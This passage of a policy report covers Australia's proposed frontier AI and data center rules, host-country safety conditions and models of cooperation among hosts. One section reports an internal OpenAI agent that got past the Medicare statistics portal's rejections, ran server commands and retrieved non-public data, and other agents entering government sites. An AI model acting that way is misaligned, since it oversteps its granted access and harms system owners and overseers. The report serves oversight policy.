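California deals with internal use more directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, which must include how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for such companies.

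Ball would go further and regulate frontier AI companies rather than individual models. He argues that developers change their models almost every week, so a single model is a poor basis for rules. Rules for a company could also cover its internal models, research practices and security procedures. Ball proposes voluntary private certification, but a government could use the same idea in a compulsory sales rule.

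A country could require any frontier developer that sells there to report serious incidents involving any of its models, released or not. Such a rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack wherever OpenAI ran the test. Australia has moved towards duties on all companies operating there. The developer could object that the country was regulating research with no connection to its territory, and the US government might treat the rule as a trade dispute. The country would also have to rely on documents from abroad. If the developer also uses a campus in the country, officials can check at least part of its account against the operator's records, and they can suspend its models at the site if the developer refuses to answer.

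## Australia's AI standards, 2025 to 2026

Australia wants to host frontier training and is writing the rules for it. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the government went from voluntary guidance for data centers to a promised law on data centers, AI training and the conduct of frontier developers. None of the new duties was in force in early December 2026.

### From guidance to a promised law

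The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing law. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), listed enforceable online safety codes, criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes, and reviews of how copyright and health law apply to AI. The government also ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers train on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. That decision became the companies' main complaint about training in Australia.

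In March 2026 the government published its expectations for data centers. Mondaq (2026) lists five headings: the national interest, the energy transition, water, skills and jobs, and research and local capability. Federal agencies would deal first with the proposals that best met the expectations, and energy-intensive projects that could not show they met them would face a slower process. Like Britain's later Covenant, the expectations offered faster processing in return for commitments about the site. None of the five headings concerned testing AI models.

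Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on July 15 that the expectations would become mandatory. The official release, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton), said large data centers would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs and cut demand when the grid needs it. The government also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the announcement as a reversal of the government's earlier preference for voluntary standards. In August the state leaders agreed that the federal government would legislate the standards and the states would keep control of planning.

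In *AI in Australia's interests*, the speech that accompanied the release, Albanese also explained the timing. He argued that Australia can set terms because AI needs land and energy, but only before companies have built what they want. The obsolescing bargain, in which a host government gains leverage once a company has sunk its investment, would normally favor waiting. It doesn't favor waiting with developers that rent their computing, so Albanese is probably right about the companies that train the models.

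### The thresholds in the September consultation

The prime minister's department published a consultation paper in September. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026) says that investment must come "on terms that work for Australians", but also that the country cannot go without it. Mondaq (2026) summarizes the proposed thresholds, which depend on the size of a site's eventual grid connection.

| Grid connection | Proposed treatment |
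|---|---|
| Below 30 MW | Excluded from the standards |
| 30 to 100 MW | Baseline requirements, still to be decided |
| Above 100 MW, or a portfolio of 150 MW or more | Substantial requirements |

The substantial requirements would apply to the 300 MW campus and to a company with two 75 MW sites, so a company could not avoid them by splitting one large project into smaller ones.

These requirements concern the site and its surroundings. The company would have to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all its demand, and retire renewable certificates equal to its yearly consumption, which is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours for the 300 MW campus at full load. It would also have to use recycled or non-potable water, plan for drought, consult local communities and First Nations peoples, and support workforce training.

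The paper deals with AI training separately. According to Mondaq, frontier developers "authorised to undertake large-scale AI training in Australia" might have to meet a minimum standard of safety and security, which would include reporting certain AI incidents to the government. The word "authorised" suggests that a developer would need permission to train, in addition to the data center's approvals. If so, this is the closest the government has come to proposing a host condition on AI safety, and it would bind the developer without a flow-down clause. The government also asked what information developers should have to provide, and how conditions could keep pace with the technology without leaving investors uncertain.

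A separate test for training makes sense, because a site's electrical capacity is a poor guide to what it can train. The site standards would not apply to a 29 MW data center, but it could run 14,500 of the fastest chips assumed earlier, which use 2 kW each and perform 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. Together, those chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 80 days.

Submissions closed on October 9. One open question was how to treat projects under way but not yet running when the law starts. Options include requiring a compliance plan at some point during development, and basing a company's duties on how much influence it has over a facility. The second could help separate the landlord's duties from the tenant's.

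### Early access for agencies, legal room for developers

Several government agencies told a parliamentary committee on September 18 why they wanted frontier training in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyberintelligence agency. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) quotes her as saying that ASD already uses the most advanced models available, but that its access is "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Models hosted in Australia would make that access more resilient. She also suggested that the government could force companies to give it early access to their newest models, so that it could test them and propose safety improvements.

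Bradshaw said ASD was learning about AI agents that escape their test environments "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". Three days earlier, her agency had heard that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but this was not yet public.

Chris Crozier of the Defence Department said the military could not depend on technology abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off", and wanted the chips, data and software in Australia. Cameron Gifford of the prime minister's department hoped for "access and influence" with the companies, which would make it easier for police to talk to them about threats to life.

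A campus in Australia would not guarantee all this. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, points out that an American operator in Australia must still obey the US government. She cites a US directive of June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Americans could therefore still control Crozier's off switch even if the chips were in Queensland. Merchant would use the new standards to make American companies' data center projects conditional on commitments to supply Australia with inference, which would also be a host condition but would secure access to AI rather than its safety.

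Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that training sites give Australia more leverage than inference sites. In an interview in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (Walker 2026), she estimated that companies' internal models are two to three months ahead of those the public can use. If she is right, early access could give the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) that much time to prepare for a new model's hacking abilities.

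Developers want a change in copyright law in return. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department, which leads the copyright consultations, told the committee that copyright was the developers' "key concern". Australian law currently prevents them from training in the country on Australian works without permission. In a submission reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training*, Anthropic accepted that the government had ruled out a broad exception and instead proposed "a narrow form of conditional approval". It was open to conditions that support Australian creators, such as investment. OpenAI asked for a "balanced copyright framework" that lets models learn from publicly available information, with opportunities for rights holders to collaborate.

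Both companies linked the request to data centers. OpenAI has agreed to take capacity at a campus that the Australian company NextDC plans in Sydney, and Anthropic is a partner in the Queensland project. The Straits Times does not report that either company offered agencies early access in exchange for the copyright change.

Documents tabled in September showed that the government was considering a compromise that would allow training on copyrighted works if developers signed payment deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Many creators want deals with all rights holders and consider the existing law adequate. Priestley argued for a compromise on the grounds that artists now have very little control or payment, and that attracting AI training to Australia would give the government more leverage over the terms.

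A conditional approval of the kind Anthropic proposes would suit a safety condition well, because the government would grant it to the developer itself and could withdraw it if the developer refused testing. The threat of withdrawal would apply only to future training runs, since withdrawal wouldn't remove what a finished model has already learned.

Legal permission to train on copyrighted work in Australia is a weak incentive for developers, because they already train in the United States. A change in Australian copyright law would mostly remove a disadvantage of the Australian site. If the government made that permission conditional on payments to artists, early access and safety tests, a developer would compare the whole package with continuing to train in the United States.

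In its final report in late November, the committee took a middle position. According to Piper Alderman, it wants companies that train AI models in Australia to pay for Australian content, and to negotiate a commercial deal wherever the rights holder is easy to identify. It did not expressly recommend requiring them to get permission first. Senator Pocock dissented, arguing that developers should have to seek permission and that copyright law should stay unchanged for three years while the authorities enforce it.

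### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that the company puts on its public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, which the agency Services Australia runs. The portal rejected its requests several times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*.

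The agent then found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, created a small test file, and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

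The dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on November 23.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach after a review of billions of test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public |
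| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells ASD and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 24 | Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) is among the public reports |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery one day earlier, to August 11. Either way, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it.

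The government then added a nine-day delay of its own. Services Australia rated the breach "low impact", and a briefing for its minister said there were no regulatory implications. On September 19, the agency's head of information security told a minister's adviser that he had not contacted the AI Safety Institute because his team had been focused on checking and repairing the portal. He also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, after the minister's staff began to worry that the company would announce the breach first.

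OpenAI agents had entered at least three other Australian government sites by September. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. He described a new system that monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm when they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. The company also said it would support a mandatory disclosure system. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

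### Whether hosting terms would have produced an earlier report

The specimen condition for the 300 MW campus would probably not have covered this agent, because it applies only to models that a developer trains or runs at the site. OpenAI's Sydney campus was not yet operating, and nothing published suggests that the company had used the internal model anywhere in Australia.

But if OpenAI had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, partly at an Australian campus, the break-in would have been a reportable incident because the model gained access that nobody had given it. The table compares the delays.

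| Delay | What happened | Specimen condition | Specimen condition with real-time alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 54 days | 54 days | Almost none |
| Discovery to first notice | 29 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| First notice to the AI Safety Institute | 9 days | None | None |
| Total | 92 days | 55 days | About 1 day |

Under the condition, the institute would have learned of the break-in around August 13, about 37 days before it actually did. A little over a week of that gain comes from naming the right recipient. But the longest delay would have stayed the same, because OpenAI could not report the break-in before noticing it. Real-time monitoring would have made a larger difference than the legal deadline, provided it detected the break-in.

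The institute would not have caught the problem by testing the model beforehand, because the model was still in training and the specimen's testing duty had not yet begun. The operator would have had little chance of catching it either, because the agent had a legitimate reason to visit public health websites. A list of approved sites might well have included the one it attacked, and the network traffic could have looked like ordinary research.

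Twenty-four hours may also be too slow when a flaw is still open. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers usually exploit a vulnerability about 10 hours after its discovery. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded its flaw. A reporting rule could require the developer to warn the affected system's owner at once and notify the institute within the day.

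If a duty on every frontier developer operating in Australia had included unreleased models, it would have covered the incident wherever OpenAI ran the agent. With the same deadline, it would have saved the same 37 days without requiring an Australian campus. In this case, a host condition would have helped mainly with the investigation, by giving officials some of the logs.

### Six duties for companies that operate in Australia

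The government chose a duty of that wider kind. On November 10 it announced safety and security rules for all frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the six things a company would have to do:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
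- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Information Age reports that the institute would do the independent assessments itself. Defence Minister Richard Marles argued in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) that independent assessment matters because AI is not a technology "that we can run away from".

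None of the six duties depends on having a data center in Australia. They would apply to a developer that serves Australians from Texas, and presumably to one that trains models in Queensland. Like the EU's AI Act, they work as a market-access rule. But the announcement included no draft law and did not define "operate", which could mean selling a product, keeping an office or running a data center campus. Piper Alderman points out that the government also has yet to decide which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident, and what "rapidly" means.

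This choice of trigger helps a country that wants to attract AI training. A developer with Australian customers must meet the six duties wherever it builds, so those duties give it no reason to avoid an Australian site. Only the additional duties that come with the site make Australia less attractive than other countries.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. The review proposed considering mandatory reports, with deadlines, of misaligned behavior and of cyber incidents caused by agents. It also proposed exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

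The review also asked agencies to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offense. A company would commit the offense if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The federal police had opened no investigation into OpenAI, because they had received no formal report of a crime.

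### The committee's additions

The parliamentary committee had sent Albanese early advice on October 12, signed by its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair. All six November duties have a counterpart in that letter. The letter also contained a true host condition, which the government's announcement left out. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports that the committee wanted companies to give ASD early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models in Australia.

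The final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 recommendations. It keeps the idea of early access for Australian agencies when frontier models are trained in Australia. For independent evaluation, it envisages evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", the phrase OpenAI used in September. It also calls for more funding for the AI Safety Institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

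Recommendation 25 proposes a license for infrastructure such as large data centers. Piper Alderman explains that the license would enforce national standards on power, water and location. The report does not settle who would need a license, who would issue it, or how it would fit with state planning approvals.

In that form, the license would not be a safety condition. A regulator could suspend it over a broken promise about water. But unless Parliament made model safety one of the license's purposes, the regulator would have no clear authority to suspend it if a tenant refused to let the institute test its model.

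### Building, training and operating

The table sorts the proposals by what would make a company owe each duty. All of them remain proposals.

| Trigger | Duty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building or running a large site | New renewable power, grid costs, water, consultation and workforce training | September consultation |
| Building or running a large site | Infrastructure license | Committee |
| Building or running a large site | Computing capacity set aside for public-interest uses | Committee, for consideration |
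| Training in Australia | Minimum safety and security, including incident disclosure | September consultation |
| Training in Australia | Early access for agencies | Committee |
| Training in Australia | Accountability for training data, and payment for Australian content | Committee |
| Operating in Australia | The six safety and security duties | Government, November 10 |
| Developing a model that causes harm | "Failure to prevent" offense | Rapid review, for consideration |

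Incident reporting appears under both training and operating. If the government legislates the November duties, the reporting requirement for local training will add little unless it sets a shorter deadline or requires more detail, such as records from the campus.

The standards would require early access only from developers that train models in Australia, and training is the activity a developer can most easily move elsewhere. A company that trains in Texas and sells to Australians would have to let someone evaluate its models, but not necessarily before release, and not necessarily ASD. The agencies would therefore get the early access they asked for only if Australia first persuaded a developer to train there. The government could instead require early access from every frontier developer that operates in the country, but a developer might then release its newest models in Australia late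 or not at all.

### Objections to the plan

Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who evaluate models and investigate incidents. The AI Safety Institute opened only in early 2026, but an industry department official told the committee that it had already recruited Australians from Silicon Valley.

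Merchant argues that the institute should concentrate on national security evaluations informed by intelligence about adversaries, because the United States can get general testing elsewhere. That focus would make Australia more useful to Washington but leave fewer people for the broad evaluations that the November duties seem to require.

The Australian Academy of Science objects that the public would gain too little from the data centers. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, it welcomes reserving computing capacity but considers this insufficient, and proposes a 2.5 percent levy on the revenue of AI companies, hyperscalers and data center operators. At the Carnegie model's figure of nearly $200 million a month for a new 100 MW site, the 300 MW campus would earn about $7 billion in its first year. The levy would be roughly $180 million, nine times the illustrative cost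 of a safety compliance program. If Australia adopted both, the levy would be far more likely than the safety requirements to drive a project away.

Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns* reports that Burke and the head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, have raised the possibility that foreign states could use local data centers for interference. The November duties would not resolve this concern, because they apply to frontier developers and not to every data center owner or operator.

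### The status of the bill

The timetable for the legislation has moved back and forth. In July Albanese planned to bring it to parliament early in 2027. In September Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, hoped to introduce it before the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. By November the government expected to publish further details before the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027. On December 2, Piper Alderman still described the reforms as subject to further legislative steps.

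Egan said in August that Australia had "a month or months, rather than a year" to attract large-scale training. Companies are already seeking approval for large campuses, and the government has not decided how the standards will treat projects that begin before the law takes effect. If the 300 MW campus applied now, officials could use the March expectations and investment screening, but they could not yet require the developer to report an incident like the one at the Medicare portal.

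## Common conditions among several host countries

A company can avoid one country's safety condition by building in another. If several host states adopt the same minimum condition, moving between them no longer helps, because the company meets the same duties at each site. It can still leave the group, so its outside option becomes the best site outside the group. The company accepts the condition when:

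*c ≤ V(host) − V(outside)*

Suppose the 300 MW campus is worth $30 billion to the company in the host state, $29.9 billion in a neighboring country and $28.5 billion at the best site anywhere else. Acting alone, the host could impose at most $100 million of costs. That is too little for the compliance program, which costs about $250 million over the project's life. If the neighbor adopted the same condition, the limit would rise to $1.5 billion.

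### A game with two hosts

The neighbor may prefer to stay out and take the campus. The table shows what each government can expect in the earlier race-to-the-bottom example, where the sites are identical and each government values the campus at 100 and the condition at 30.

| | B keeps the condition | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the condition | 65 each | A gets 0, B gets 100 |
| A drops it | A gets 100, B gets 0 | 50 each |

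Each does better by dropping the condition whatever the other does, so both end up with 50.

If the sites are identical, undercutting is the better choice for any government that values the campus more than the condition. If both governments valued the condition at 120, each would get 110 if both kept it, compared with 100 from undercutting. Each would still have to trust the other to keep the condition, because a government that is alone in keeping it gets nothing.

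An agreement can deter undercutting by penalizing it. With the original numbers, a government that expected its partner to keep the condition would also keep it if the penalty were above 35. With a penalty above 50, it would keep the condition whatever its partner did.

Sharing information lowers the penalty needed. In the table, a government benefits from the condition only if it gets the campus. But if the two countries share test results and incident reports, both learn about the model wherever the company builds. Each can then expect 50 from its chance of getting the campus and 30 from the information, or 80 in total, so a penalty just above 20 is enough. The 30 is slightly too high, since only the country with the campus can inspect the site.

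Future projects can also discourage undercutting. Suppose that after one government undercuts, both drop the condition for good. The government that undercut gains 35 now and loses 15 on every later project. At a discount rate of 8 percent, those losses have a present value of about 42 if a project comes every four years, but only about 32 if one comes every five. Two hosts that expect frequent projects can therefore keep the condition without a formal penalty, as long as each would notice if the other quietly stopped enforcing it.

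### When an outside host has a comparable site

Now suppose a third country has an identical site and no condition. If both members keep their conditions, the company builds in the third country and the members get nothing. A member that drops its condition alone has an even chance of getting the campus, for an expected value of 50. If both drop their conditions, each has a one in three chance, for an expected value of about 33. The agreement now leaves its members worse off than they would be without it.

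The result changes if the outside site takes longer to open. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a six-month delay costs a 100 MW American site $353 million, and an 18-month delay costs $877 million. For a 300 MW site, the costs are about $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion. If the third country needed six more months to supply power, the company would accept the $250 million program and choose between the two members. It might still leave if a condition delayed a worldwide release.

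Hosts outside the group can also run short of power. If companies want 10 GW of new capacity abroad by 2030 and outside hosts can power only 6 GW by then, companies must build the other 4 GW in member countries or wait. If the members can power 8 GW between them, they will still compete for those 4 GW, so they will need a rule against undercutting one another.

### How much of the scarce capacity the group holds

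To apply this to real countries, a group would need to estimate, for its members and the main alternatives, the spare power available by a given date, the large grid connections companies could get by then, and the frontier capacity developers plan to install. A country's existing compute is a poor substitute for these estimates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that France, which has few AI chips by American standards, has identified four sites near power stations that allow "almost immediate grid connection".

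Total electricity output gives a rough idea of how much data center demand an outside host could meet. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. Data centers drawing a constant 10 GW would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 11 percent of that. The Gulf could therefore host some very large campuses, but Epoch AI expects AI data centers to need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, and the Gulf would struggle to supply most of that.

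Grid queues overstate demand. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" when developers have to pay. If the same share disappeared in Britain, the 73 GW of proposed data centers would shrink to about 24 GW. Grid rules also affect how much can be built. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could have room for about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers could cut their demand 1 percent of the time. But that would make it easier to build in the United States, the alternative to hosting abroad, as well as in Europe.

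Planned frontier capacity is the hardest figure to get, because companies keep their building plans secret. Who will use the capacity also matters, because a group of host countries with a tenth of the world's new data centers would have little influence over a frontier developer that rented none of them.

### One set of tests for several hosts

A workable agreement would cover only testing, incident reports and security, and leave power, water and tax to each country. Suppose a developer trains a model at a campus in one member country and serves customers from campuses in two others. One country's institute would lead the testing and issue a certificate recording which weights, safeguards and tools it had examined. The other two countries would accept that certificate, an arrangement called mutual recognition. They could add missing tests, such as tests in their own languages, but not repeat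 the lead institute's work.

Mutual recognition also lowers the developer's cost of meeting the condition. Suppose $12 million of the $20 million annual program pays for model tests and company-wide security audits, and $8 million pays for work at the site. Three separate programs would cost the developer $60 million a year. If all three countries accepted the same tests and company-wide audits, the total would be $36 million. The site work would still have to be done in each country, because each campus has its own guards, locks and network.

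Developers might seek out the most lenient institute. Medical device makers in the EU can choose among certifiers whose approval counts in every member state. One certifier approved the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. After the scandal, the EU introduced joint inspections of certifiers. A group of hosts should therefore assign the lead institute rather than let developers choose it, set minimum staffing levels, and let any two members ask for a retest.

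For incidents, the developer would send its 24-hour notice only to the lead institute, which would forward it to the other members.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so only the lead institute should hold unreleased models and detailed logs. The other members would get its conclusions, and a few officials with security clearance could read the rest on its premises. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards.

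Finally, members would promise not to waive, postpone or stop enforcing the condition to attract a project. They could still compete on speed, electricity and tax. The CPTPP contains similar promises about environmental and labor law, but such clauses can be hard to enforce. In 2017 the United States lost a case against Guatemala under another trade agreement because it could not prove that weak enforcement of labor law had affected trade. The hosts' rule should therefore not require proof of a motive or an effect on trade. It could require members to publish every exemption, and it could count any exemption for a single project as a breach.

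If a member country breached the conditions, removing it from a shared fast track for investment would hurt it more than refusing to recognize its certificates, provided the fast track saved companies time. A developer that had gone there to avoid testing would hardly care whether other members recognized the certificates.

### What the network of AI safety institutes does now

Governments already have a network that could develop common tests. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada,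 the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network completed its first best-practice document around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. AISI says it covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records of a test. Further guidance will focus on AI agents. These methods are for evaluators and don't set a level of risk at which a host should refuse a model.

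Members have also run joint tests. A 2024 pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1, which the institutes could test without Meta's permission because anyone can download its weights. Exercises in 2025 covered several languages and AI agents. The founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), says only that members may test together and share results "as appropriate".

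The network has no legal right of access to models, so each member depends on its own laws and agreements. The EU has powers under the AI Act, but it would need confidentiality agreements before passing restricted findings to partners outside the EU. Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

Britain nearly lost that voluntary access in 2026. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. In October, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reported that British testers were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump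 Policy*, called this a reversal of US policy. Asked whether the access would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Promises that hosts have already made

Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 contain much of what a shared minimum would need, but neither is binding. In the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched on September 21, Finland and Norway ask developers for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders supporting the call, including those of Australia,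 Canada, Germany and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

Governments and companies then signed the Paris Call on November 9. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the framework will draw on the network's work and that signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models.

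According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not. A host negotiating with OpenAI could ask it to write the promise it made in the Paris Call into the access agreement for its campus. This would give the host a contract to enforce, which the Paris Call does not provide.

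Britain and Canada have come closest to mutual recognition. In their October agreement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), they plan interoperable security standards "to enable recognition" of good practice. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations and share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. France, Japan and Singapore are outside the Five Eyes, so a group of hosts that included any of them would need another secure channel.

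### Carnegie's proposal for allied fast tracks

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies, led by the United States, that would build and govern AI infrastructure together. Members would speed up investment screening for one another's AI infrastructure projects. They would also recognize one another's safety tests and adopt common standards for transparency, third-party testing and incident reports. The coalition would not need a formal organization, and smaller groups could handle particular subjects.

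The main aim is to help democracies build faster than their authoritarian rivals. Common testing rules would spare companies from differing requirements, but a group of hosts would also want to stop companies from playing members off against one another. The two aims are compatible if a project must accept the common safety condition before it can use the fast track.

Saving three months on a 300 MW project is worth about $530 million to the company, twice the cost of the compliance program. But faster screening saves that time only if screening is what delays the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the grid connection is the biggest problem for most operators. In Britain or Germany, a shared fast track would therefore save little time unless members also moved these projects up the grid queue.

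Developers have their own reasons to want common tests. In June, Sam Altman told G7 leaders that the world needs an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", SecurityWeek reported. He did not endorse making data center approvals depend on those standards.

### Hosts that want different things

Australia wants early access for its intelligence agencies, while Britain's Covenant emphasizes secure computing for public services. Canada has a voluntary agreement with AI companies on data center noise, pollution, water and electricity, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries could monitor models in different ways.

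Host countries can agree on a narrow set of minimum conditions without sharing all these aims. Each could negotiate separately over water, public computing or intelligence access, and other countries would not need to recognize those terms.

A difference in how much governments value safety is harder to overcome. If one member valued the condition at 10 and the campus at 100, the penalty needed to stop it from undercutting the others would rise from 35 to 45 without shared information, or from 20 to 40 with it. The group could offer that country something else it wants, such as training for its testers or a place on the fast track. If that is not enough, leaving the country out of the agreement is probably safer than having a member that does not enforce the rules.

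### The United States as ally and main alternative

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, builds quickly and is home to most frontier developers, so it is companies' best alternative to a group of host countries with common conditions. The group could remove that alternative by including the United States, but it might then have to accept American limits on testing. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American member of the network, said in February that this member would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

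Host countries that adopt a common condition don't need to outbid the United States for every project. American sites are short of power and face growing opposition, and some customers need computing nearby. The hosts can therefore attract projects that add to a company's American capacity, as long as meeting the condition is less of a burden than waiting for another American site. They could reduce that burden by accepting American test results where the tests measure the same things.

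This does not solve the access problem, because Washington could forbid a developer to give an unreleased model to foreign testers. The developer would then have to break either the host's condition or American law. The agreement could exempt the developer from fines in such a case but keep the model off every member's campuses until the testers get access. That would give the developer a commercial reason to ask Washington to lift the ban. Idle data halls in several countries would put more pressure on the developer and Washington than idle halls in one, but Washington might still refuse if it considered the model a security risk.

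### Projects that go to less careful hosts

If only a small group of host countries set common conditions, they could drive projects towards countries with weaker security and no testing. A developer might build the same campus in the Gulf, for instance, and the group would lose the investment and the information. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn American companies against relying too heavily on the Gulf, because of its governments' ties to China and the risk of war.

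Members can limit this by starting with incident reports and basic security, which cost little, and requiring testing only once enough countries have joined. For example, the testing requirement could take effect when members control half of the large grid connections available outside the United States before 2030. Until then, no member would lose a project by requiring tests that its main competitors did not.

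Some apparent competitors might also join. The United Arab Emirates endorsed the Call for Control, and Bahrain endorsed both declarations. Signing a declaration is easy, so the group should judge these countries by whether they admit testers and report incidents.

The group could also set conditions on access to its members' markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers require testing and audits before a company can sell in any of their countries. A developer that moved its campus to the Gulf would still have to meet those requirements for the models it sold in member countries.

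The group can also lose a campus without losing access to the developer's models. If a developer has three campuses in the group and moves two away, the specimen condition's testing duty still applies to any covered model it keeps running at the third. The work that leaves may include the developer's riskiest experiments, so the group should try to attract training as well as the machines that serve local customers.

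## How host conditions fit with international compute governance

Even a large group of host states would leave out most of the world's AI compute, which is in the United States and China. Researchers have therefore proposed worldwide forms of compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centers to govern AI development. Although these remain proposals, they matter to a host state because they would give it duties at sites like the 300 MW campus. It can prepare for some of those duties when it writes its own condition.

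*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Belfield proposes an agency to inspect the largest computing clusters, backed by an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that don't comply. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines safety rules and chip controls with a promise to share the benefits of AI.

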